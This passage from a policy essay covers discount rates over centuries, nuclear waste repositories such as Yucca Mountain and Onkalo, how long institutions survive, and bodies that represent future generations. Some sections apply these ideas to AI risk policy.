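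But the uncertainty has to be about something that lasts. If the economy drew a new rate at random every year, high and low years would largely cancel out over a century, and the equivalent rate would barely fall. Freeman and Groom examined British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary ups and downs were too small and short-lived to justify much of a decline in the rate. They found a substantial decline only when they allowed for the possibility of permanently lower growth. Many people in their survey expected this, with growth falling from 1.5 to 1 percent over the next century. On this evidence, the riskless rate should fall by about 0.75 percentage points over 100 years and very little after that.

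The economist Christian Gollier pointed out that the uncertainty behind Weitzman's argument can also seem to support the opposite conclusion. If a government asks what a dollar invested today would be worth in 1,000 years and averages the possible values, the highest possible rate dominates, because compound growth at 3.5 percent produces so much more than growth at 1 percent. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict in a joint 2010 paper by accounting for how much people would value extra money in each case. A dollar matters more in a future where growth has been poor, so once they weighted the outcomes accordingly, both methods gave the same rate, and it declined towards the lowest possible value. Their result assumes that shocks to the rate are permanent, which the British data support only in part.

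### When members of a group disagree

A government might hope to avoid choosing a discount rate by combining its citizens' own rates. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that if people each discount at a constant rate but their rates differ, any method of combining their preferences that follows every unanimous preference and does not let one person decide everything must produce choices that are inconsistent over time. The group will make plans that it later wants to abandon, even if it learns nothing new and no member changes their mind.

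Suppose two ministers with equal influence must choose between a benefit of 100 in a century and a benefit of 102 one year later. One discounts future benefits at 1 percent a year and the other at 5 percent. The patient minister prefers to wait for the 102, and the impatient one prefers the earlier 100. But the impatient minister discounts both benefits by more than 99 percent today, and so hardly cares which one the government chooses. If they add up their present values, the patient minister prevails and the government plans to wait.

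A century later, two successors with the same discount rates reconsider the choice. The earlier benefit is now immediate, so both ministers value it at 100. The impatient minister values the later benefit at 97, and the patient minister values it at 101. The average for waiting is about 99, so the government takes the immediate benefit. A parliament could repeat this indefinitely, with each generation taking the immediate benefit while sincerely planning for its successors to be patient.

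A finance ministry can remove the inconsistency by imposing one constant rate on everyone, but it may then reject something that everybody wants. Suppose one minister discounts at 1 percent and another at 5 percent, and a project yields 10 now, costs 100 in fifty years and yields 150 in a hundred years. The project is worth about 5 at 1 percent and about 2 at 5 percent, so both ministers favour it. At the compromise rate of 3 percent, it is worth minus 5. The patient minister favours the project for its distant gain and the impatient one for its immediate gain, but at 3 percent the two gains together are worth less than the cost.

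The theorem does not show that the inconsistency must be large, and it does not apply to a group whose members agree. A schedule that declines because of uncertainty may also lead a government to revise its plans, which is reasonable if the government has since learned something about growth. But a law meant to last for centuries will come before many legislatures whose members disagree about the future, and even if they vote carefully, their votes cannot guarantee a stable plan.

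### The risk that nobody will be there

A catastrophe that ended civilisation would cancel every later benefit, so even someone with no pure time preference has reason to discount those benefits for the chance that it happens.

HM Treasury describes the Green Book's *L* of 1 percent as an allowance for disruptions such as natural disasters, together with a small premium for projects that pay off mainly when the economy is doing well. Nobody intended it as the yearly chance of human extinction, which at 1 percent would leave humanity almost no hope of surviving 1,000 years. Freeman and Groom object that *L* mixes the risks of extinction, individual death and obsolescence in unspecified amounts. They keep the 1 percent, but reinterpret it purely as a premium for economic risk. A new railway, for example, brings the most benefit in a boom, when people need it least. Because a pandemic programme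 helps most in bad times, they subtract half a percentage point from its discount rate instead of adding 1.

Treating the risk of catastrophe as a fixed part of the discount rate causes a further problem when a policy aims to make catastrophe less likely, because the policy then changes the rate itself. Suppose civilisation produces one unit of value each year for as long as it survives. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is *h* and there is no other reason to discount, the expected total is 1/*h*.

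- With a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the total is 1,000 units.
- A policy that permanently halved the risk would raise the total to 2,000 units, so it would be worth as much as the whole expected future had been before.
- A policy that removed the risk for one year only would add about 1 unit, because it would give civilisation an extra 0.1 percent chance of enjoying the 1,000 units.

Pure time preference makes these numbers much smaller. With *δ* at 0.5 percent, the total is 1/(*δ* + *h*), or about 167 units, and permanently halving the risk adds only 15. Two officials who agree about the danger and the policy's effect could therefore disagree about its value, with one putting it at 1,000 years of civilisation and the other at 15.

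The formula also implies that the distant future gives a government less reason to reduce the risk for a single year when the world is more dangerous, because another catastrophe will probably arrive soon anyway. If the yearly risk were 1 percent and stayed there, a policy that cut it by a tenth of a percentage point for one year would add only 0.1 units. David Thorstad has used this reasoning against longtermists who believe that the risk is high. They can reply that the danger may be temporary, and that a civilisation that survives the next century could be safe for a very long time, but that reply depends on a forecast about later institutions.

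### Should time itself count?

If wellbeing is discounted at a rate *δ* of 0.5 percent a year, one unit today counts as much as about 147 units in 1,000 years. At 1 percent, the figure is about 21,000. Ramsey called this kind of discounting "ethically indefensible", since a person's pain is no less bad because it occurs later. The economist Nicholas Stern took nearly the same view in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government. He set *δ* at 0.1 percent, solely to allow for the possibility of extinction.

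The main objection to impartiality is that it might demand too much of the living. Partha Dasgupta, another economist, tested Stern's values in a simple economy with no technical progress, where investments return 4 percent a year. In that economy, the best saving rate is (*r* − *δ*)/(*ηr*), where *r* now stands for the return. If *δ* is 0.1 percent and *η* is 1, as Stern assumed, people should save 97.5 percent of their income, a conclusion hardly anyone accepts.

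This does not mean that *δ* should be higher. If *η* is 2, the same formula gives 49 percent, because extra consumption then does much less good for rich descendants than for their poorer ancestors. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a more direct answer: if the worry is that morality demands too much, we should say that nobody has to make very large sacrifices, not pretend that later people matter less. A discount rate is also a poor way to limit sacrifice, because it would reduce the weight even of a harm that we could prevent with almost no sacrifice.

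Others defend a positive *δ* on democratic grounds. Citizens prefer earlier benefits, and a government that overrides their preferences may seem to have no mandate. This argument is serious when the same people make the sacrifice and receive the benefit, but much weaker when the benefits go to people who cannot vote, because the living then decide how much other people count. Some philosophers also think that a community may give special weight to its own members and their children, as parents do. That could justify caring less about strangers in a thousand years, but not a steady yearly reduction, since our ties to people in 2900 are hardly closer than our ties to people in 3000.

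Experts disagree about *δ*, the rate of pure time preference. When Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje surveyed about 200 of them for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), the most common answer was zero and the median was 0.5 percent. In February 2026, Britain's Treasury told officials to use the standard discount rates first, and to repeat the calculation without pure time preference for any project lasting more than 50 years. A benefit of $1 trillion in a century is worth about $51 billion today on the first calculation and $77 billion on the second. The second set of rates also continues past year 300, at 0.86 percent, so $1 trillion in 1,000 years is worth about $9 million today.

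Freeman and Groom want to end this double calculation. They recommend one rate for each level of risk and each time band, so that officials produce a single answer. They also want officials to publish the undiscounted costs and benefits for each period, so that fairness can be discussed separately. Those figures would show ministers who gains and when, but would not give them a rule for acting on that information.

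### Applying the calculation to AI

No government is known to have published a cost-benefit analysis of an AI policy that counts its effects over centuries. Britain's Green Book would apply to such an analysis, since it covers regulations and other policies as well as construction. But advanced AI would affect almost every term in the formula.

If AI raised the growth of consumption per person to 10 percent a year, the Ramsey formula with the reviewers' values for *δ* and *η* would give a discount rate of 13 percent, and a $1 trillion benefit fifty years from now would be worth about $2 billion today. If growth stopped, the rate would be 0.5 percent and the same benefit would be worth $779 billion. Officials cannot look up the right rate in a table when their policy may determine which of these futures occurs. The high rate would also be wrong for many of the benefits at stake, because great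 wealth makes extra consumption less valuable but not survival or political freedom.

Freeman and Groom recognise part of this difficulty, noting that "transformational" projects may change the growth rate of the whole economy and recommending a detailed analysis of each one. They do not discuss AI. If officials extended the proposed schedules to 1,000 years, against the reviewers' advice, a benefit of $1 trillion in 1,000 years would be worth about $156 today from a standard project and $407 million from an insurance project. The reviewers class pandemic and counter-terrorism programmes as insurance projects. A measure to prevent an AI catastrophe resembles these programmes, but someone would have to decide whether to class it with them, and that decision would affect the calculated value more than any estimate of what the measure could achieve.

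Governments can justify reducing a large, near risk without calculating so far ahead. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value that American agencies already place on preventing a death. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones can therefore justify substantial spending without counting future generations, provided the risk is real and the spending reduces it.

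Discounting is least suited to decisions that nobody can reverse. For "extinction or lock-in", Freeman and Groom recommend real options analysis, which they mention in a passage about the environment but which applies more generally. Suppose a government must decide whether to permit the release of an AI system that nobody could withdraw. The release is equally likely to bring benefits worth 100 or harm worth 80, so its expected value is 10 and an ordinary calculation favours it. If a year of research would reveal which outcome to expect, the government could wait and permit the release only if it would be beneficial. Waiting would then be worth about 48.5, even after discounting at 3 percent for the delay. But if a company in another country would release the same system anyway, waiting would not prevent the harm and would lose its advantage.

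## Have political institutions ever planned or lasted for thousands of years?

Nuclear waste is the main case in which governments have written laws to cover thousands of years. Since the 1980s, American regulators have protected people 10,000 years in the future from the radioactive waste we will leave them, even though harm to those people counts for practically nothing at the official discount rates.

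### Limits for the next million years

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant lies in a salt bed about 650 metres under the New Mexico desert and takes waste from nuclear weapons production. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued general rules for such sites in 1985 and later revised them. An operator must show that the chance of radioactive releases above certain amounts is less than 1 in 10 over 10,000 years, and that the chance of releases above ten times those amounts is less than 1 in 1,000. The operator may not count on guards or maintenance for more than 100 years after disposal. After that, containment depends on the salt, which slowly closes around the waste. The EPA certified the plant in 1998, and the first waste arrived a year later.

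Planning for 10,000 years did not prevent the plant's worst accident so far, which was caused by a packing mistake, not geology. In 2014, year 15 of the plant's operation, a drum burst underground because workers had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. The plant took no new waste for about three years.

The government planned a separate repository for spent fuel from power stations at Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. The EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* describes how the period covered by the safety standard grew from 10,000 years to a million. The agency's 2001 standard limited the dose to a person living nearby to 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years. (Americans receive about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.) But Congress had told the agency to follow the advice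 of the National Academy of Sciences, which in 1995 had recommended a limit that would apply when the risk was greatest. According to Eureka County, Nevada, which followed the project closely, the academy thought the dose might peak several hundred thousand years from now. In July 2004 a federal appeals court therefore struck down the 10,000-year cutoff, without finding that the standard failed to protect anyone.

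The EPA first proposed a limit of 350 millirem a year for the period from 10,000 to 1 million years after disposal. In 2008 it settled on 100 millirem a year for that period and kept the stricter limit for the first 10,000 years. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* describes this as the first federal attempt to regulate public health so far ahead. No politician had to campaign for the million-year horizon, because Congress had required the EPA to base its standard on scientific advice and a court enforced that requirement.

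The limits also avoid the problem of discounting. Even at a discount rate of 1 percent a year, it would not be worth spending a cent today to prevent a $1 trillion harm in 10,000 years. The EPA instead capped the dose that one person may receive in a year, whenever that person lives. The cap does not treat all generations equally, since it becomes nearly seven times as high after 10,000 years. But discounting a harm by the same factor over that period would require a rate of only about 0.02 percent a year.

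### How politics stopped Yucca Mountain

No waste has ever gone into the mountain, so the million-year limit has not yet protected anyone. GAO's *Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how the plan stalled. A 1982 law committed the federal government to start taking spent fuel from power companies by January 1998. In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to consider only Yucca Mountain, although Nevada and several Native American tribes strongly opposed the choice. Nevada's governor vetoed the site in 2002, but Congress overrode him. The department applied for a licence in 2008, but the next administration declared the site unworkable in 2009 and abandoned the application in 2010. Congress has provided no money to develop the site since then.

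Barke and Gurley (2014), in *Public Policy Models in Deep Time*, partly blame the delay at Yucca Mountain on Barack Obama's wish to win Nevada in the 2008 presidential election. They distinguish "policy time", the period for which a problem exists, from "political time", the period for which institutions attend to it. The policy time of nuclear waste is many thousands of years, whatever Congress does, but its political time at Yucca Mountain was less than thirty years.

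Lack of money did not stop the project. Reactor owners had paid fees into a fund for it, which had taken in about $63 billion, including interest, and spent under $12 billion, according to Department of Energy accounts. But officials needed approval from Congress to spend the money, so a fund meant to secure the project still depended on each year's politicians. Taxpayers now pay the reactor owners damages for storing fuel that the government promised to collect. GAO put the damages at almost $9 billion by September 2020 and reported an official estimate of another $30.6 billion to come.

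In July 2026 the department selected five other states as candidates for new nuclear sites that would include waste storage. The five states had volunteered, which Nevada never did. *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage* (Patteson, 2026) reports that the country had by then accumulated more than 95,000 metric tons of waste. Yucca Mountain is still the only lawful site, and a department spokesperson expected that Congress would have to change the clause that makes it so (Pahrump Valley Times, *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’*). Straight Arrow's *The US has a nuclear waste problem* reports that the federal government plans to put no money into the new sites.

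### Finland's repository

Finland started at about the same time and has come much further. In 1983, its government set a timetable for disposal to begin in about 2020. The municipality of Eurajoki, which had a legal right to refuse the repository, voted to accept it in 2000. The national decision in principle came that December, and Parliament approved it in May 2001, according to a government text on the news site NordenBladet. Posiva, a company owned by Finland's two nuclear power producers, began digging the Onkalo tunnels in 2004.

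In October 2026 the Finnish government gave Posiva an operating licence, the world's first for a spent fuel repository. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the company may dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. It cannot begin until the nuclear regulator completes a final inspection, and it has given no starting date. The licence runs to the end of 2070, but disposal will probably continue until the 2120s. Workers will then fill the tunnels and close the site, and the state will take over responsibility for the fuel.

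Onkalo is therefore a strong example of planning, but nobody yet knows how well it will perform. Finland's political institutions must also keep attending to it for about another century, almost as long as the country has been independent (since 1917).

### What made such horizons possible

Governments could plan so far ahead for nuclear waste because they narrowed the problem to a physical question. Scientists know how quickly each radioactive substance decays, and they can study how metal corrodes and how water moves through rock. The Yucca Mountain standard required the Department of Energy to assess earthquakes, volcanoes, climate change and corrosion over a million years, but barred it from predicting changes in society, human biology or technology. The radiation dose had to stay below a limit for an imaginary resident who was assumed to eat and drink much as people in the area do today.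 Nobody expects Nevada to have the same way of life in 100,000 years, but without this assumption officials could not have calculated a dose.

The planners also tried to keep the waste safe without a caretaker. Homeland Security Newswire's *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse* explains that storage keeps waste under management, while disposal aims to isolate it without relying on people forever. At Onkalo, copper canisters, clay and more than 400 metres of bedrock have to keep the waste in place. Finland's nuclear regulator, which has overseen the project for decades, concluded that the repository meets the safety requirements for an operating licence, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Posiva repository clears safety review* reports. If the barriers work, the Finnish plan requires political institutions to manage the waste for about 140 years, counting from 1983, instead of many thousands.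 If the authorities had a 0.5 percent chance each year of neglecting the task for good, they would have a 61 percent chance of keeping at it for another century, but practically no chance of guarding the waste for ten thousand years.

A design that needs no caretaker can make mistakes harder to correct. Between 1967 and 1978, the German government put about 126,000 drums of waste into Asse II, a former salt mine. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) recounts that from 1971 workers mostly tipped the drums in with a wheel loader, partly because nobody expected to take them out again. In 1988, salt water was found leaking into the mine. Parliament ordered the waste removed in 2013, and engineers are still planning how to do it. France has taken a different approach from Finland and requires its planned repository to remain reversible for at least a century. This makes errors easier to correct,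 but it requires institutions that last long enough to correct them.

Finally, it was easy to say who should pay. Nuclear power companies produce the waste and earn money from the electricity, so governments can charge them while the reactors run. Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026) reports that Teollisuuden Voima and Fortum, which own Posiva, must ensure it has enough money for the work. These companies can spread the cost over many customers, and living people gain too, because the waste no longer sits near their homes. Finland's success therefore doesn't show that voters would accept a large sacrifice purely for people in the distant future.

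### How long constitutions, states and policies last

If a task does need a caretaker for a thousand years, the caretaker must have a very low risk of failing in any given year. An institution with a constant yearly risk *h* of failing has a (1 − *h*)^1000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. For an even chance, *h* must be about 0.07 percent, or 1 in 1,400. The table shows how many of 10,000 institutions founded together we should expect to survive at different yearly risks.

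| Yearly risk of failure | Survivors after 100 years | Survivors after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 260 | practically none |
| 1% | 3,660 | fewer than one |
| 0.5% | 6,060 | 67 |
| 0.07% | 9,320 | about 5,000 |

National constitutions are close to the top row of the table. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton examined written constitutions since 1789 and found that half are likely to fail within about 19 years. That corresponds to a yearly risk of about 3.6 percent, which is about fifty times the risk that would give a constitution an even chance of lasting a millennium.

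Elkins and his co-authors found that constitutions tend to last longer when many groups help write them, and when they are detailed and reasonably easy to amend. A constitution may therefore survive because later generations can change what it requires, which is a problem for anyone who wants to fix a rule for a thousand years. The US Constitution protected slavery when it took effect in 1789 but has prohibited it since 1865. Laws can also outlast constitutions. France has had more than a dozen constitutions since the Revolution, but its Civil Code of 1804 is still in force, though with many changes.

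States last longer than constitutions, but they do not seem to become safer with age. Marten Scheffer and colleagues, in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), analysed hundreds of pre-modern states with methods that biologists use to study death. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity requires this risk to keep falling as a regime grows older. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, inequality and growing complexity may weaken old states, but their data do not show which is responsible. All their cases are pre-modern, and AGI might remove some of the old causes of collapse, so the pattern may not hold for future states.

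A policy can also matter for a long time without anyone planning for it to. *Persistence in Policy*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, compares proposals that narrowly won referendums in American states with proposals that narrowly lost. Because luck largely decides such close votes, the two groups should be otherwise similar, and later differences between them probably result from the vote. He found that a narrow win made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later.

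This is a better input for Tarsney's model than a simple count of old laws, because it accounts for both the repeal of winning policies and the later adoption of losing ones. It suggests that the effects of policy choices fade more slowly than one might expect. But if the difference were 40 percentage points after a century and kept shrinking at the same average rate, only about 0.01 points would remain after a thousand years. Referendum results may also persist because most of the questions drop off the agenda after the vote, whereas a rule that cost AI companies billions of dollars would probably stay on it longer.

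### What survived in the long-lived exceptions

A few institutions have come through a millennium or more, though often something other than the original organisation has survived.

The Catholic Church has the best claim to have remained the same organisation over the centuries. It has had bishops in Rome since antiquity, and Catholics still recite a creed from the fourth century. This continuity broke down between 1378 and 1417, when two and later three men claimed to be pope. The Church's survival has not preserved its politics, which have changed far more than its creed. Popes ruled a state in central Italy for over a thousand years and lost the last of it in 1870. In 1864 Pius IX condemned the idea that people should be free to choose their religion, but in 1965 a Church council declared religious freedom a human right.

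Dutch water boards have kept their purpose, although most of the individual boards have disappeared. Farmers and landowners began forming them by the 13th century to maintain dykes and drain land. The boards still collect their own taxes and hold their own elections, but mergers have reduced their number from about 2,600 around 1950 to 21. Their purpose has lasted partly because flooding is still a danger. If a board neglects its dykes, the people who pay for them may soon have water in their houses, so each generation has a selfish reason to continue the work.

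Since 690, builders at Ise in Japan have replaced the main shrine about every twenty years with a new one of the same design on a neighbouring plot. The most recent rebuilding, the 62nd, was in 2013. No part of the present building is ancient, but the practice has lasted. A young carpenter can learn the work at one rebuilding and teach it at the next. Civil wars interrupted the cycle for more than a century in the 15th and 16th centuries, but later generations revived it. Such an interruption would have destroyed an organisation with no one left to restart it.

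Sometimes little more than the name and craft of an institution remain. Kongō Gumi, a Japanese temple builder that traced its history to the year 578, was an independent family firm until it ran into debt and became a subsidiary of a larger construction company in 2006. Its name is still in use.

### Survivorship bias

Copying what these institutions have in common might not help others last. If each of 10,000 institutions faced the same 0.5 percent risk of collapse every year, about 67 would survive for a millennium by luck alone. A historian who studied only those 67 might notice that many of them had rituals, land and strict rules of succession, and conclude that these features had protected them. But the other 9,933 might have had the same features, and to find out, the historian would have to study them too, as Elkins and Scheffer and their colleagues did with failures.

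Averages can also make institutions seem to become safer with age. Suppose half of them face a risk of 1 percent a year and the other half 0.1 percent, and that these risks never change. The average risk starts at 0.55 percent. After 500 years almost all of the fragile institutions have gone, and the average risk among the rest is about 0.11 percent, although no institution has become safer. Someone might mistake this for the falling risk that escape velocity requires. The same effect makes the finding about ageing states more striking, because the early loss of fragile states should have lowered the measured risk, but it rose.

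### What carries over to AI

Limits on nuclear waste suggest a way to write law for the distant future without a discount rate. A legislature could cap the risk that an AI developer may impose on the public, require an agency to follow independent scientific advice, and let courts enforce that requirement. AI developers are also few and easy to identify, so a government could charge them now for inspections or safety research. But Yucca Mountain shows that neither the legal standard nor the money will be enough if politicians can withhold funds every year and the people most affected have never agreed to the plan.

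The scientific part would be much harder. Experts could estimate when radiation from Yucca Mountain would peak, but they have no comparable method for AI. They also couldn't tell a regulator to ignore changes in society and technology, since those changes are the reason for concern. A radiation dose limit remains useful as long as human bodies stay much the same, but a limit for a particular kind of AI system could be out of date within a few years.

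Restricting AI also differs from burying nuclear waste because it involves rivals. A company may move abroad or redesign its product to escape a rule, whereas groundwater does not adapt to what engineers build. Finland loses no military advantage to its neighbours by burying its waste, and it can finish burying it even if every other country fails to do the same. A country that restricts AI has to worry about what others will do, so it may need an agreement that lasts as long as the danger.

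Long-lived institutions offer some guidance for governing a technology that keeps changing. Like a Dutch water board, an AI regulator could keep a stable purpose while revising its methods. But the Dutch remember what their boards are for because they regularly face floods, and a regulator guarding against a rare catastrophe might go decades without a reminder. Regular exercises could maintain skills, as rebuilding the shrine does at Ise, but they would have to change with the technology, while the carpenters at Ise can follow the old design.

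The most useful lesson of Onkalo is to reduce how long institutions have to stay attentive. A regulator with a 0.5 percent risk of ending each year has an 86 percent chance of lasting thirty years and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a thousand. A government is therefore much more likely to supervise AI successfully through a few dangerous decades than to enforce a ban for a millennium. But the supervision would have to leave the world safe after it ended, and nobody has found an AI equivalent of a canister sealed in rock. The AGI-enforced constitution that MacAskill describes would come closest, since it would not need human caretakers. However, a mistake in its design could be even harder to undo than emptying Asse II has been for Germany.

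## Have bodies that speak for future generations changed decisions?

Because people not yet born can't take part in politics, several countries have set up public offices, committees or assemblies to represent them. Members of these future-generations bodies usually serve for a few years and depend on the parliament or government of the day for funding.

### Israel's power to delay

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in March 2001, through a bill that Yosef Lapid and five other members had proposed. Its only commissioner was Shlomo Shoham, a judge who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution committee. A paper by the Knesset Commission for Future Generations (2016), put online years after the commission closed, includes a translation of the law. The Knesset had to send the commissioner every bill. If he decided that a bill mattered to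 future generations, the committee handling it had to invite him and give him time to collect data and write an opinion. A summary of his opinion went with the bill to the full chamber. He could also demand documents from ministries, local councils and state companies, although a minister could withhold them on grounds of national security, foreign relations or public safety.

The law did not mention a veto, but it let the commissioner judge how much time he needed. He could therefore hold up a bill by saying that his opinion was not ready, and a delay of a few weeks at the end of a session can kill a bill. The World Future Council, a campaigning foundation, holds that the commission had an informal veto, according to NCSDs' directory entry *National Commission for Future Generations*. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017)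 quotes Shoham's view that delaying bills risked "drawing antagonism from all sides". He rarely used the power, and only behind the scenes. That makes his influence hard to trace, since nobody kept a public list of bills changed to avoid a delay.

He did sit on the steering committee for a law to make pensions compulsory, after mistaken forecasts had left Israel's pension funds in deficit. Compulsory workplace pensions began in 2008, after the commission had ended. He may have helped to shape them, but he was one member of a committee, and the deficit would have forced the government to act anyway.

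The commission had its own line in the Knesset's budget, but the Knesset set the amount. When Shoham's five-year term ended in 2006, nobody replaced him, and members later abolished the post. They objected to its cost and to its authority to interfere in their work. One complained that the commission had not distinguished between supplying facts and "determining morally what is good and what is bad". Any body with this mandate would find that complaint hard to avoid, because it has to go beyond projecting the water supply in 2050 and judge how much of today's farming the people of that time would want us to give up to protect it.

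### Hungary and Finland

Hungary's parliament gave its ombudsman for future generations more formal powers. Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, took office in 2008 with a few dozen staff. He could investigate complaints, call on a company to stop damaging the environment, and take it to court if it refused. He could also comment on bills and ask for official permits to be suspended. In one case he opposed a straw-burning power station planned at the edge of the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage site. The plant was never built, though winemakers and local campaigners had fought it too.

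Hungary's new constitution, which came into force in 2012, merged the country's separate ombudsmen into a single office. The guardian of future generations became a deputy there, who can still investigate and give opinions but needs the chief commissioner's agreement to bring a case before the Constitutional Court. The post has kept some influence. In 2018 the court struck down a law that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. The deputy had argued against the law, but the country's president referred it to the court. The judges relied on a clause protecting natural resources for future generations, which is part of the same constitution that weakened the ombudsman.

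Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future has almost no power to stop anything. It began as a temporary experiment in 1993 and became permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are members of parliament from the various parties, and parliament funds it like other committees. Once in each electoral term, the government submits a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. It rarely handles bills. Tyler John, who wrote *Longtermist Institutional Reform* with MacAskill, describes it in a talk as a think tank for matters of long-term interest (John, in *Representing future generations*). The committee's clearest achievement is that every Finnish government now has to write down where it thinks the country is going, but it is difficult to name a law that would have been different without the committee.

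### Wales

The Welsh commissioner has left the fullest record. The Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 requires public bodies to set objectives that contribute to seven national goals, and to weigh long-term needs as well as immediate ones. The commissioner mostly gives advice, but can also review how a public body works under section 20 of the Act. The body must then take reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations, unless it has a good reason not to or decides on another way to address the issue.

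The office is small. It received £1.4 million a year under the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, according to TransportXtra's *Relief road not the only transport issue*. By 2025 its funding was £1.6 million, the economist Calvin Jones told the inquiry behind *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. The office is supposed to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, about £19,000 for every £1 of the office's funding.

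Its best-known case concerns the Welsh Government's plan to build a 14-mile relief road for the M4 around Newport. Howe told a public inquiry that the plan conflicted with the Act, a suggestion the government called "wholly unwarranted" in April 2018 (Rhodri Clark, *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*, 2018). The inquiry concluded that the road, by then expected to cost £1.4 billion, was good value for money, but the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the plan in June 2019.

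Howe's part in this is disputed. Fisher's *Societal change in Wales* calls her intervention a major factor. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2019) welcomed the decision and recalled having criticised the road as a short-term, 20th-century solution. But Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019) quotes Drakeford as giving very significant weight to the damage the road would do to protected wetlands on the Gwent Levels, which he could have done without a future generations law. The government had also changed leaders between rebuking Howe and overruling the inquiry, as Drakeford became first minister only in December 2018. Two weeks after the decision, Howe was arranging a meeting with officials because they still disagreed about what the Act meant, which suggests that the Act had not settled the question (Clark (2019), *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations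 Act*). Howe probably made it easier for Drakeford to refuse the road, but the evidence does not show that he would otherwise have built it.

The 2026 review found the same difficulty throughout the Act's first decade. Several witnesses, including Howe, said it is hard to prove that the Act caused any particular decision. The auditor general reported that the Act was influencing longer-term planning, but that some public bodies had given it little or no explicit consideration. The current commissioner, Derek Walker, said Wales was not on track to meet the seven goals. The Institute of Welsh Affairs warned of "future-generations washing", in which officials use the Act's vocabulary and carry on as before. Nobody has evaluated the Act in a way that could separate its effects from other causes. The government had only worked out how such an evaluation might be done, and noted that a later minister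 might not want one.

Much of the review concerns enforcement. No one has successfully used the Act to overturn a public body's decision, although campaigners have tried to overturn planning permission for fast-food outlets. The legal scholar Caer Smyth explained that the Act's duties are mainly procedural. A court could therefore ask whether a council had considered the long term, but not whether its decision was right. Howe used the section 20 power only twice, and no other commissioner has used it. Accounting rules prevent the office from carrying money over to pay for a review the next year, and the committee called the effect on the commissioner's work unacceptable.

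The committee asked the next government to consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges and giving the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, control of the commissioner's appointment and funding. Ministers currently choose and pay the person who reviews them. Health bodies and some councils opposed stricter enforcement, fearing that officials would concentrate on proving compliance instead of cooperating with the commissioner's office. That fear is reasonable, but the current arrangement already produces a lot of paperwork. The Vale of Glamorgan council said its local partnership spends nearly half of each five-year cycle preparing an assessment and a plan.

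### International commitments and AI

The Welsh example has spread. Gibraltar also has a commissioner (Jesuit European Social Centre, *Institutions for Future Generations*, 2023), and international organisations have taken up the language of future generations. In September 2024, UN member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations alongside the wider Pact for the Future. The Declaration commits them in general terms to take account of future people, but it is not legally binding. It took note of a proposal for a UN envoy for future generations but created no body that could hold a state to its promises. As of late 2026, its first formal review is scheduled for 2028.

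The European Union has given the task to a politician. In December 2024 Glenn Micallef became the first European commissioner with intergenerational fairness in his title and was told to prepare a strategy for it. In 2025 the Commission asked a panel of randomly selected citizens for recommendations. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaigning organisation, wrote in April 2026 that the subject was climbing political agendas in the EU and elsewhere. A strategy can influence the laws that the Commission proposes, but it does not give anyone the right that the Israeli and Hungarian officials had to delay a law or challenge it on behalf of people not yet born.

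None of these bodies is known to have changed a binding decision about advanced AI. Israel's commission could examine technology, but it closed long before advanced AI was an urgent subject. Finland's committee has studied AI for years, and in 2021 its members questioned a language model, GPT-3, at a hearing. The hearing informed members but did not commit Finland to any policy. The Welsh review's eight recommendations cover prevention, reporting, partnerships and enforcement, and none concerns AI. Limited jurisdiction may be part of the reason, since a Welsh commissioner who reviews councils and health boards has no authority over companies in California. But Welsh public bodies also buy and use AI systems, and the commissioner could review that.

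### Four proposed reforms

Based on Israel and Hungary, John and MacAskill think that bodies with a veto or a similarly decisive power are currently too partisan to outlast an election. They therefore recommend three modest reforms for now and a radical one for later decades.

The most modest proposal is a research institute inside government that would choose its own subjects, follow long-term trends, summarise research for legislators and analyse the likely effects of policies. Professional associations might select the researchers so that politicians could not, and the legislature might have to read the reports and respond to them. The main precedent is the US Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 survey, 91 percent of congressional staff rated its reports as useful or very useful.

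The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that such institutes would give good advice. In a discussion of his *Evaluation of Longtermist Institutional Reform*, he points out that experts in the 1970s commonly expected oil production to peak by the 1990s. He argues that a long-term institute would have shared that belief and told the government to stockpile foreign oil, at great cost to the poor. But the United States had a comparable institute at the time, the Office of Technology Assessment. John and MacAskill cite an estimate that its studies of synthetic fuels, which the government was subsidising because it feared an oil shortage, helped to save about $60 billion. This case shows that researchers with a long-term brief need not recommend the most expensive precaution, though one success does not show that such bodies usually recognise a widely shared error.

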